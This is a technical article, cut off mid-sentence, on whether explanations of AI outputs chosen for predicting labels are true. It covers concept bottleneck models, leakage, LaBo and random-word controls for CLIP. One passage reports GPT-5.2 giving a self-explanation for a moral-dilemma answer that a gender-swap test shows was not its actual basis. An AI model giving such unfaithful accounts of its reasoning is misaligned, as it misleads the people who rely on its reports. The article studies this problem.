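# Explanations selected for predictive usefulness versus explanations selected for being true

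## What it means for an explanation to be true, convincing or useful

An explanation of an AI system's output is a sentence, a list of properties or a marked-up copy of the input that is meant to show a person why the system gave that output. People want explanations because most modern systems are opaque. A neural network that sorts photographs or scores loan applications consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave an output by reading them. The field that tries to provide the reasons is called interpretability, or explainable AI.

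A method could usually give many explanations for the same output, so it needs a way to choose which one to show people. Often it chooses the explanation that best predicts something, such as the correct label or the system's next answer. People may also want the explanation to be true, but selecting for prediction doesn't ensure this. A true account of why a system labelled a bird "tern" should help anyone guess the label, but so would an explanation that only repeats the answer in other words, and a method that searches hard enough for predictive explanations may find one of that kind.

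### Three families of explanation

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the label from those scores, which also serve as the explanation. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these models are attractive because a person can inspect the concepts behind a decision and correct the decision by correcting them. The standard test for such models on images is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

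Feature attribution marks or weights the parts of the input that mattered for the output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might get a list of the entries that counted most against the application. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple model on records from a lending site to predict who would default. They then gave each of an applicant's features a Shapley value, which is the feature's contribution to the output, calculated with a formula from game theory.

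A language model can also give a self-explanation, which is its own statement, before or after its answer, of why it gives that answer. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of self-explanations from 18 models. In one task, they gave the model a few lines about a patient, such as age, chest pain and cholesterol, and asked whether the patient has heart disease, and why.

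### True of the input, true of the model

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of seabirds into terns and gulls. It receives a picture of a common tern with the legs out of frame and outputs "tern", with the explanation "red legs". Common terns do have red legs, but the classifier could not have detected them in this photograph.

An explanation is *faithful to the input* if it correctly describes this particular image, text or record. The invented "red legs" explanation fails this test, and real data contain the same mistake. Concept models on CUB normally train on one list of concepts per species, shared by every photograph of that species. Saralajew and colleagues show a bird whose list includes a leg colour although its legs are not visible. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to work around this defect in an experiment with two species of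 sparrow. The researchers kept only photographs that clearly showed all the relevant body regions, so that participants could check each concept by eye.

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) address this problem in programs that write a sentence to justify a bird's label. If most cardinals have a red beak, such a program can learn to write "red beak" for every cardinal without using the image. They wanted phrases that both distinguished the class and matched the image, so they trained a separate model, called a critic, to score how well each phrase fits some region of the photograph. They call the resulting explanations rationalisations, since these give evidence for the label but don't describe what happened inside the network.

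For that account, an explanation has to be *faithful to the model*, meaning that it states what the system's output depended on. The usual test is a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original. Mayne and colleagues give the example of two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. The language model gives them different answers, so age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. With the tern, one could paint out the bird's black cap, or take another photograph in which the legs do show and recolour them. If the output changes with the cap but not with the legs, "red legs" is a false explanation of the classifier's output as well as a false description of the photograph.

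Concept bottleneck models make it harder to judge whether an explanation is true. Such a model may base its label on a score named "red legs" that is high for a photograph because of the shape of the head. The label then depends on the red-legs score but not on red legs. Saralajew and colleagues call a score of this kind "predictive, but not visually grounded". Anyone who assumes that the score measures what its name describes will misunderstand the model, even though they can see how it calculates the label from the scores.

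Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) warn in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of over 110 methods. For example, language models encode the tense and number of words even when both are irrelevant to the task. A classifier could likewise encode leg colour accurately and never use it.

An explanation can fail in the opposite way to the tern's, by being right about the input and wrong about the model. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to go straight. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, which was true, and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men, so its first answer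 did not depend on that principle alone.

Chen and colleagues' paper on Shapley values uses "true" in another sense that causes confusion. Its title contrasts being true to the model with being true to the data, where "data" means regularities in the world, not the particular record being explained. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while another gave it some because it correlates with features the model did have. They defend both results, for different purposes. A loan applicant needs to know about the bank's actual model, and changing the features that the first method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the second ranked highest. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any single model,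 and in a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the second method recovered more of them. "Terns have red legs" is true to the data in this sense, even though it is false of the photograph.

### Convincing people

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating two properties. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing or if it matches the reasons they would give. It is *faithful* (faithful to the model, in the terms above) if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Neither property guarantees the other, as two extreme examples from Lyu and colleagues show. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If someone instead asked people which features they would use and presented their answer as the model's reasoning, the explanation would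 be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

The explanation "red legs" is plausible to a birdwatcher who reads only the words, but much less plausible to one who also looks at the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge has no picture to check the explanation against, so a false one is harder to catch.

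They conclude from this that people's opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also conclude that tests should not rely on the correct labels, since a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a method selects explanations because they point to the correct label, then wherever the model errs, the method gives reasons for an answer the model did not give.

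Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions: that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly on inputs it treats similarly, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. Lyu and colleagues reject the first assumption. They point out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps, which seems a decisive counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg do not insist on these assumptions. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. That seems right, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

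Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, draw a different distinction, between *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model fits the data, and *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. They add *relevancy*, which is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A description of the bird classifier teaches little about terns if either the classifier or the description is poor, however good the other is. The two accuracies often trade off, because simple models are easy to describe but may fit complicated data badly.

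Descriptive accuracy is close to faithfulness to the model. Predictive accuracy is a property of the classifier, not of the explanation, so it differs from the predictive criteria that follow. A tern classifier that is right 95% of the time has the same predictive accuracy whether its output comes with the explanation "red legs", the explanation "black cap" or no explanation.

### Predicting and deciding

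An explanation is *label-predictive* if a *reader*, who may be a person or another model, can work out the label from it. If the bird system attaches "red legs" to every photograph it labels "tern" and to no others, a reader who has seen a few examples will recover the label every time. That is weak evidence that the explanation is good. *REV* (2022), a paper on scoring written rationales, points out that this kind of test measures whether a rationale predicts the label but not how much new information it gives to justify that label.

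*Behaviour-predictive* is a stronger requirement, because the explanation has to help the reader predict the system's output on other inputs. Mayne and colleagues treat this as the practical test of faithfulness and measure it by simulatability gain, which is how much more often a reader predicts the system correctly when given the explanation. How well "red legs" would do depends on the inputs. Red legs and terns mostly go together in ordinary photographs with the legs in view, so the reader would predict well there. If the legs were recoloured, a reader who believed the explanation would expect the output to change, and would be wrong if the classifier relies on the cap.

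An explanation is *helpful to people* if those who get it make better decisions than those who do not. Only an experiment with people can establish this, and it would not establish that the explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more because they look better, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones and perform better. Yet every highlight is false as a claim about what the model relied on. In the tern example, the explanation could improve or worsen people's decisions, since someone who looks for the legs and finds none may reject a correct answer.

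*Leakage* occurs when label information reaches the reader by some means other than the content of the explanation. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies it in written rationales, which leak the label by restating or paraphrasing the answer. Leakage can also occur through the choice of which features to show, and is then called encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), one method revealed a single pixel of each handwritten digit, from which its reader named the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel is far too little to identify a digit, but the selecting model had already classified the digit and conveyed the result through its choice of pixel.

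### The selection argument

Why should leakage be something to expect, rather than an occasional accident? The argument is short, and it uses one quantity from information theory. The *mutual information* between an explanation E and a label Y is the amount by which knowing E reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(E;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|E)

Here H(Y) is the reader's uncertainty about the label before seeing the explanation, and H(Y|E) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. For two equally likely labels, H(Y) is 1 bit.

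1. A method chooses explanations, from some set of candidates, so as to make I(E;Y) as large as possible, where Y is the label the system predicts.
2. I(E;Y) can never exceed H(Y), and it equals H(Y) whenever Y follows from E without error.
3. Y follows without error from any one-to-one code, meaning one fixed phrase for each label.
4. I(E;Y) depends only on how often each explanation occurs together with each label. The input appears nowhere in it, and neither does the meaning of the words.
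5. So if the candidates include such a code, no true explanation can score higher, and nothing in the objective asks whether E describes the input.

Some real methods start from the opening premise. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, define the optimal explanation as the one with the greatest mutual information with the prediction, given what the user already knows. In their set-up, the explanation and the prediction are both functions of the input, so the prediction is an optimal explanation of itself unless the set of permitted explanations excludes it. They restrict this set, and their worked example allows only small groups of input features. They list comprehensibility, informativeness and the amount of computation required as considerations for choosing the set, but they don't list truth.

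To illustrate the objective's effect, suppose the classifier labels half the photographs "tern" and half "gull". A black cap is visible in 90% of the photographs labeled "tern" and 30% of those labeled "gull". The explainer can output either "black cap" or "no black cap".

If it always reports what is in the picture, "black cap" appears on 60% of photographs. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can compute it from how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the phrase. That uncertainty is 0.971 bits overall, 0.469 bits among the terns and 0.881 bits among the gulls. The average for the two groups is 0.675 bits, so an accurate report of the cap provides about 0.30 bits of information about the label.

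Now suppose the explainer writes "black cap" whenever the classifier outputs "tern" and "no black cap" whenever it outputs "gull". The explanation then carries the full 1 bit, but it is false for one tern in ten and three gulls in ten, or 20% of all photographs. An optimiser that moves from honest reporting to this scheme gains 0.70 bits and is not penalised for the errors. If the two phrases are swapped, 80% of the explanations are false and the score is still 1 bit. Writing "red legs" for every tern, whether or not the photograph shows its legs, scores the same.

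Jiang and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions that need a little common sense, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. They compared relevant facts supplied by people (Norris is a person, people can ride horses) with a bare statement that the answer is true. On a simple measure of how much each rationale helped a trained model predict the label, the facts scored 0.121 and the bare statement scored 0.673. Adding the facts before the statement left the score at 0.673, even though the facts are the only part that explains anything.

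Restricting the set of candidate explanations can make one kind of falsehood impossible. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that selects a fixed number of input features to maximise their mutual information with the model's output. Its explanations cannot contain red legs that are out of frame, because they show only pixels that are in the picture. The implied claim that the output depended on those pixels can still be false. This is the method that let a reader name digits from one pixel.

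### What the argument leaves open

A predictive explanation can still be true. Under the scheme that attaches "black cap" to every tern, four in five explanations are correct, and if the classifier relies on the cap, many of them are also correct about the classifier. But their high score is not what makes them true. An accurate description detailed enough to determine the label would also score 1 bit. It would tie with the code, so choosing between them would require another criterion, and a preference for short explanations would favor the code.

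An explanation can be true and still predict little. "Black cap", reported honestly, carries 0.30 bits of information. "The bird is outdoors" may be true of every photograph in the set, and it would then carry none.

The argument also assumes a reader who has learned which phrase goes with which label. A model trained on pairs of explanations and labels will learn this, and Lyu and colleagues note that the cue can be as slight as a punctuation mark. A person who takes English words in their usual sense would be badly misled by the swapped phrases. Selecting explanations that help an untrained person predict the label therefore somewhat favors phrases whose usual meaning fits the label, while selecting for mutual information does not.

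The objective here concerns the label of the given input, so the simplest way to cheat is to encode that label in the explanation. A bare code for "tern" doesn't help predict what the classifier would output if someone painted out the bird's cap. Selecting explanations for how well they predict behaviour on changed inputs therefore removes this way to cheat, though a false explanation may still predict well on the changes the test includes.

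## Concept lists chosen because they separate the classes

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, set two requirements for a sentence that justifies a bird's label. It must mention features that distinguish the species from others, and it must describe the particular photograph. A caption about a large swimming bird with a black back and a white neck accurately describes their photograph of a western grebe, but it would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species lists distinguishing features, but the photograph may not show them.

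Their program writes a sentence one word at a time, using the photograph and the species that a classifier has predicted. Its training objective has one part for each requirement. A relevance loss penalises the program for giving low probability to the words that people had written about the same photograph. For the discriminative loss, the program samples a sentence w, and a second model estimates from the sentence alone how probable the correct species C is. That probability is the reward:

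R(w) = p(C | w)

Training makes highly rewarded sentences more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the photograph, so "red eye" gets the same reward for a grebe with its head underwater as for one facing the camera. Only the relevance loss counteracts this.

With the reward, the second model recovered the species from 59% of the program's sentences, compared with 22% for a version that only learned to describe photographs. Adding the discriminative loss also made the sentences more like people's descriptions, raising their score from 44.7 to 56.7 on a standard measure of shared phrases that gives rare phrases extra weight. But this measure is a poor test of whether selecting for the label also made the explanations truer, because a program that received only the species name scored 43.8, while one that received only the photograph scored 42.0.

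A better test is to give the program a wrong label. When Hendricks and colleagues labelled a cliff swallow "painted bunting", the program described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", which matches a painted bunting's colours. The photograph still had some influence, since the program mentioned the red spot on one downy woodpecker's head but not for another woodpecker that lacked it.

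The 2018 follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added the critic that scores how well phrases fit the image. For each photograph, Hendricks and colleagues drew 100 candidate sentences from the earlier program and split them into phrases. One model located each phrase in the photograph, and the critic then scored the whole set. They trained the critic by altering details in sentences written by people, such as changing "red head" to "black head", and having it score the original higher.

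They then asked people to check the phrases against 2,000 test photographs. In the results table, 62% of the sentences the critic chose were entirely correct, against 52% when the program chose sentences for fluency alone. (The running text gives 60% and 51%.) So almost half of the sentences chosen for fluency contained a false phrase, and the critic, which was built to catch such phrases, reduced the number of faulty sentences by only about a fifth. In one failure, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence said its beak was red.

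### How Language in a Bottle chooses its concepts

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts, and experts are expensive. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated the work with a method called LaBo:

1. GPT-3, a large language model, generates 500 sentences about each class from prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". Another model cuts them into short phrases, and a filter removes class names.
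2. An algorithm selects some of the phrases for each class, 50 by default.
3. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, scores every selected phrase on every image. CLIP represents the image and the phrase as two lists of numbers, and the score is their dot product.
4. A linear layer predicts the label from a weighted sum of the scores. Its training starts with extra weight between each class and the phrases selected for it.

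The second step chooses phrases to maximise a weighted sum of two terms, discriminability and coverage. The sum is submodular, so a phrase adds less when the list already contains more. This guarantees that repeatedly adding the best remaining phrase will get within a fixed factor of the best possible total.

To calculate discriminability, LaBo averages a phrase's CLIP scores over the training images of each class. It then divides each average by the total for all classes, which gives shares p(y|c) that add up to 1 for phrase c. The discriminability of the phrase is

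D(c) = Σ p(y|c) log p(y|c)

where the sum runs over the classes y. This is the negative of the entropy, so it is highest, at zero, when one class has the whole share.

If the four classes are terns, gulls, pelicans and cormorants, a phrase such as "has feathers" might have a share of 0.25 for each. With natural logarithms, its score is 4 × 0.25 × log 0.25 = −1.39. If "black cap" has a share of 0.7 for terns and 0.1 for each of the others, its score is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.94. LaBo therefore ranks "black cap" higher, although "has feathers" is true of every bird in the set.

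Swapping the shares doesn't change the score, so a phrase that GPT-3 generated for terns but that CLIP associates mainly with gulls also scores −0.94. The phrase is connected to terns only because GPT-3 was writing about terns in the first step.

The score also averages over a class. If CLIP gives "red legs" 0.3 on the half of the tern photographs that show the legs and 0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.2, the same as if every photograph had scored 0.2. No term in the objective measures whether a phrase is true of a single image, and the averages come from CLIP's scores rather than people's judgments of the photographs.

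The coverage term makes the lists more varied. It adds up each candidate phrase's similarity to the selected phrase most like it. Without this term, LaBo might choose fifty ways of saying "black cap", which would be useless for a tern with its head out of frame. But the term compares phrases only with one another, so it doesn't check images either.

### What the selected concepts were like

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 image datasets against a linear probe, a linear layer that uses CLIP's image representation directly, without concepts. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy and the probe 51.7%. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7% and the probe 87.4%. On the CUB bird dataset, again with all the training images, LaBo scored 81.9% and the probe 84.5%. People had expected interpretable models to lose much more accuracy.

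The selection step helped most when labelled images were scarce. With one image per class, accuracy was 63.0% with the selection step and 59.2% when phrases were chosen at random from GPT-3's output. With all the images, the difference shrank to 0.7 points.

In the published examples, the three most heavily weighted phrases for the arctic tern are "small white bird with a black cap", "black and white markings" and "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". The third is true of the species but can't be seen in a photograph, yet CLIP still scores every photograph on it. One of the top phrases for the water lily is "member of the nymphaeaceae family". Nymphaeaceae is the water-lily family, so the phrase is close to being the label in Latin, but a filter for class names doesn't catch it. One of the top phrases for the horse, in a dataset that also contains trucks, is "large bed in the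 back for carrying cargo".

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's knowledge of flowers is largely non-visual. They also noticed that when they replaced GPT-3's phrases with text from Wikipedia and the dictionary WordNet, the new phrases were closer to the class names in CLIP's representation. A phrase that is effectively a synonym for the label in that representation predicts the label very well. Yang and colleagues think this closeness explains why the human-written text was often slightly more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but less interpretable.

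The LaBo paper also had people rate the concepts. *Factuality* is the share of ten images of a class that raters judged a phrase to describe. *Groundability* is the same share for the ten images on which CLIP scores the phrase highest. On ImageNet, LaBo's phrases did better on both measures than randomly selected GPT-3 phrases and the human-written text. Averaged over the 11 datasets, selection raised factuality slightly, from 22.8% to 24.0%, but lowered groundability from 22.5% to 14.1%. On the bird dataset, factuality rose from 23.1% to 28.0% and groundability fell from 23.1% to 15.6%.

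The drop in groundability matters more for the explanations, because the classifier uses CLIP's scores. If people can find a phrase in only about one in seven of the images that CLIP matches to it most strongly, a high score is poor evidence that the image shows what the phrase describes. Yang and colleagues think selection favours specific phrases, which CLIP has trouble recognising. The ratings are noisy, since pairs of raters agreed only 70% of the time and some datasets have very small images, but the drop in groundability is large.

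### Tests against expert labels

In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's scores with expert labels for the 312 expert concepts that come with CUB. A linear layer on the scores named the species correctly 75.8% of the time, but the scores' concept accuracy was only 24.4%. On a dataset of animals, the figures were 90.1% and 49.0%. The researchers found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to other parts of its body. A mostly red bird might therefore score highly for "red legs" whatever colour its legs are, and the score could still help to identify the species.

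Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also measured leakage. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. Weakly related concepts shouldn't reveal much about the label, so if the model's scores predict it better than the true values do, the scores must contain extra label information. They repeated this, adding one concept at a time, then averaged the positive gaps and rescaled the result so that the maximum is 1.

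The experiments used three datasets. In Shapes3d, which contains computer-generated objects, the label is whether a red pill shape is present. In CelebA the label is the celebrity's gender, and in CUB it is the bird's species. The table compares three models: one that learned from expert concept labels, LaBo, and Label-free CBM, which is similar to LaBo but trains its own network to reproduce CLIP's scores.

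| Dataset | Model | Label score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Shapes3d | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CUB | Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
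| CUB | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

On every dataset, both CLIP-based models matched the experts' concept labels much less well than the expert-trained model did, but their predictions were often still good. On CelebA, LaBo's label score was higher than the expert-trained model's, although its concept score was about half as high.

LaBo leaked heavily on Shapes3d and hardly at all on CUB, while on CelebA it leaked about as much as the expert-trained model. So one can't assume that wrong concepts leak, or that expert labels prevent leakage. Concepts can also be badly wrong when measured leakage is low, because the measure counts only what their scores predict beyond what the true values predict.

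These results reflect CLIP's scoring of concepts more than LaBo's selection of them, because Debole and colleagues gave every model the experts' list. Using that list is also part of the reason LaBo did poorly on CUB, where it normally uses thousands of phrases. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list lets more label information through, even when the concepts mean nothing. VLG-CBM, which gets its concept labels from an object detector instead of CLIP, reached a concept score of 0.79 on CUB.

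### Better lists, or better checks

An expert can at least exclude concepts that an image can't show, such as "breeds in Greenland". Selvaraj and colleagues argue that expert lists are short, trustworthy and limited to visible features, which matters in fields such as blood pathology. Their results show that an expert list isn't enough if CLIP scores the concepts, so they added a small trainable layer and corrected it with a few expert-labelled images per class. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4% to 63.5% without reducing species accuracy, which rose from 75.8% to 81.5%. However, this method requires someone to label what is in the images, which LaBo was meant to avoid.

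Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, defend choosing concepts by how well they predict, provided that the search is good enough. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" It repeatedly removes one question and has a language model suggest replacements based on a random part of the data. The language model answers the new questions for every record, and BC-LLM then compares how probable the labels in the rest of the data are under the new and old lists. In the simplest version, it always accepts a new list that makes those labels more probable; if the new list makes them half as probable, it accepts the list half the time.

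To test whether this finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient: alcohol use, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. BC-LLM recovered these facts better than the competing methods. With 400 notes, it predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given the five true concepts. Its results did not establish which of several nearly identical questions about smoking was the right one.

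This is good evidence that the search works. It is weaker evidence that predictive concepts are true, because the true concepts in this experiment were the best predictors by design. Feng and colleagues also prove that with enough data BC-LLM converges on the correct concepts, but they define those as the ones that maximise the expected log-probability of the label. So if a shortcut predicts hospital readmission better than the patient's illness does, BC-LLM would converge on the shortcut.

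The way BC-LLM scores individual records protects it from some of LaBo's mistakes. A person asked whether a bird has a grey breast would answer no if the breast is blue. Feng and colleagues point out that a model with continuous scores might give 0.2 because of the blue breast or a grey head, which hints at the species. A yes or no answer leaves less room for such hints, although BC-LLM lets the language model give a probability when it is unsure. When shown a dog wearing rainbow wings and asked about vibrant feathers, the language model answered 0.5 and explained that the wings had no feathers.

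### Concepts the network has already learned

One can look for concepts inside a trained network instead of having a language model guess which ones might be useful. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal activity using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing. Discover-then-Name (2024) applies this to CLIP. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using the units directly as concepts and naming each one after the closest text in CLIP's representation. The units exist before anyone names them, so the choice of words can't be what makes them predictive. The name may still be wrong or describe something that can't be seen.

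De Santis and colleagues treat each concept name as a hypothesis. Their method, M-CBM, starts from any trained image classifier. For each unit, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the unit and ten that don't, and it generates a name, which must not be a class name. GPT-4.1 then labels whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images, drawn from a mix of classes so that the concept doesn't become tied to one. They train a new concept layer on these labels instead of having it copy the unit's activity, and a linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores.

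De Santis and colleagues compared methods under the requirement that five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score. M-CBM reached 73.7% accuracy on CUB, close to the original network's 76.7%. Discover-then-Name reached 38% or 48%, depending on the version of CLIP, but some of the gap between it and M-CBM may come from CLIP itself, since M-CBM could use a network trained on birds. M-CBM's concept layer also predicted GPT-4.1's answers well on test images, but those answers aren't expert labels, so this shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. De Santis and colleagues say they have no systematic way to tell whether a concept layer detects the intended feature or something that merely accompanies it. Some leakage remains, since models built on random words still do better than chance.

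*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects concepts to predict a different target, the output of an existing opaque classifier called the teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which its current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst, and looks for parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the concept model. It then adds whichever sparse-autoencoder unit active in those parts best accounts for the remaining difference. On photographs of ten kinds of object, one round added a unit that responds to toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. *AnyBottle* names the concepts only after selecting them.

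This brings selection closer to faithfulness to the model, but the concepts can still be incorrect. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, AnyBottle will reproduce it. They hope that a list of a few dozen concepts will make shortcuts easier for a person to spot. AnyBottle can also disagree with the teacher, because its final training step uses the correct labels. In a test on sentences from medical abstracts, one weak teacher had an accuracy of about 28% and AnyBottle reached 44%. It must therefore have disagreed with the teacher on many sentences, and its concepts can't explain the teacher's predictions on those.

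## Random words and random concepts as a control

Papers on concept models usually report how accurately the model classifies images. A control experiment can test whether high accuracy is evidence that the concepts mean something. Researchers replace the concepts with meaningless ones, leave the rest of the method unchanged and measure accuracy again. If accuracy stays the same, the original accuracy was no evidence that the concepts were true of the images.

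### Random descriptions for CLIP

CLIP can classify photographs without further training. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. A popular extension has GPT-3 describe each class and adds the descriptions to the prompts, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". The score for waffles is the average similarity across the waffle prompts. This raises accuracy, and the descriptions look like an explanation: the photograph shows a waffle because the object is round and has a grid pattern.

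Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, doubted that the descriptions were responsible. GPT-3 had listed things that no photograph shows, such as "a sour and spicy smell", and had given Peking duck webbed feet in a food dataset. The researchers first attached the same random handful of GPT-3's descriptions to every class, so that no description could favour one class over another. Then they removed the meaning altogether with WaffleCLIP, which adds random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m") to the class name and averages over 30 such prompts per class. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

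| Added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of another class | 55.03% |

With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions beat the random strings, but only by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Roth and colleagues think gibberish helps because any single prompt gives a slightly arbitrary representation of the class, and averaging over many variations makes that representation more robust. When they scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy across eleven datasets fell to 54.7%, just below the 55.0% for class names alone.

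In the last row of the table, the wrong descriptions did worse than none, so meaning still has some effect. The loss was largest on satellite images, at almost 10 points. But on the CUB birds, accuracy was 52.5% whether CLIP received descriptions of the right species or of another one.

Roth and colleagues don't conclude that real descriptions are useless. Adding GPT-3's descriptions changed more individual predictions than adding random strings did, in both directions, even on datasets where the random strings were more accurate overall. Descriptions and random strings also combine well. Giving WaffleCLIP both GPT-3's descriptions and a general category word such as "food" raised its average accuracy from 58.57% to 60.21%. The category word alone raised it to 59.47%, more than half of that gain. On three further datasets, adding the descriptions to the category word didn't improve accuracy.

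### Taking the class name out

All these prompts contain the class name, so CLIP can get most of its accuracy from the name whatever follows it. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that a smaller version of CLIP reached 55.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the names alone, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with the descriptions alone. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the descriptions do carry information about the images, but much less than the 59.5% suggests.

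In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) also removed the names and added a random control. The language model's descriptions then identified 11.7% of ImageNet photographs and 3.5% of CUB birds, compared with 0.1% and 0.4% for randomly assigned descriptions. So here the control does separate real descriptions from random ones, though the real ones also perform poorly.

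Ma and colleagues next used some labelled images to select descriptions that CLIP matched to one class more than to its closest rivals. These descriptions reached 50.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 41.5% on CUB. Comparing them with the random descriptions overstates the benefit of selection, because the class names had already narrowed the choice for each photograph to three classes. The random descriptions were apparently tested against all the classes, since their 0.1% is what guessing among all of them would give. Ma and colleagues conclude that descriptions help if one selects them correctly. That is right about prediction, but they selected by CLIP's scores, as LaBo does, which can favour phrases that are false of the images.

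*If CLIP Could Talk* (2024) separated descriptions that give information about the class from those that don't. In 10 of 33 experiments, almost all the improvement came from the uninformative descriptions. Of the other 23 experiments, informative descriptions alone improved accuracy in 19, and uninformative descriptions alone improved it considerably in 16.

### Random concepts in trained models

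In a concept bottleneck model, the final layer receives only the concept scores, so it can't use a class name. Random concepts can still do well. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built models for CUB from random phrases of one to five English words. CLIP scored each phrase on each photograph, and a linear layer learned to predict the species from the scores. With 512 phrases, these models were as accurate as models built from GPT-3's phrases. Their accuracy fell only slightly with 256 phrases, but sharply with 64.

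The version of CLIP in this experiment represents an image as 512 numbers, and each phrase corresponds to one direction in that space. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information in the representation. They also tried phrases that point in similar directions, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did better than random words when there were few phrases, but worse when there were many. LaBo normally uses 10,000 phrases on CUB, far more than random words needed to catch up.

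Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Suppose a network represents an image as d numbers, and each of k concepts is a random weighted sum of them. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the d numbers, with weights w. The best linear classifier on the random concepts can reproduce its output with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as one adds concepts, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as numbers.

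Their remedy is to limit how many concepts the final layer uses. The *number of effective concepts*, or NEC, is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class:

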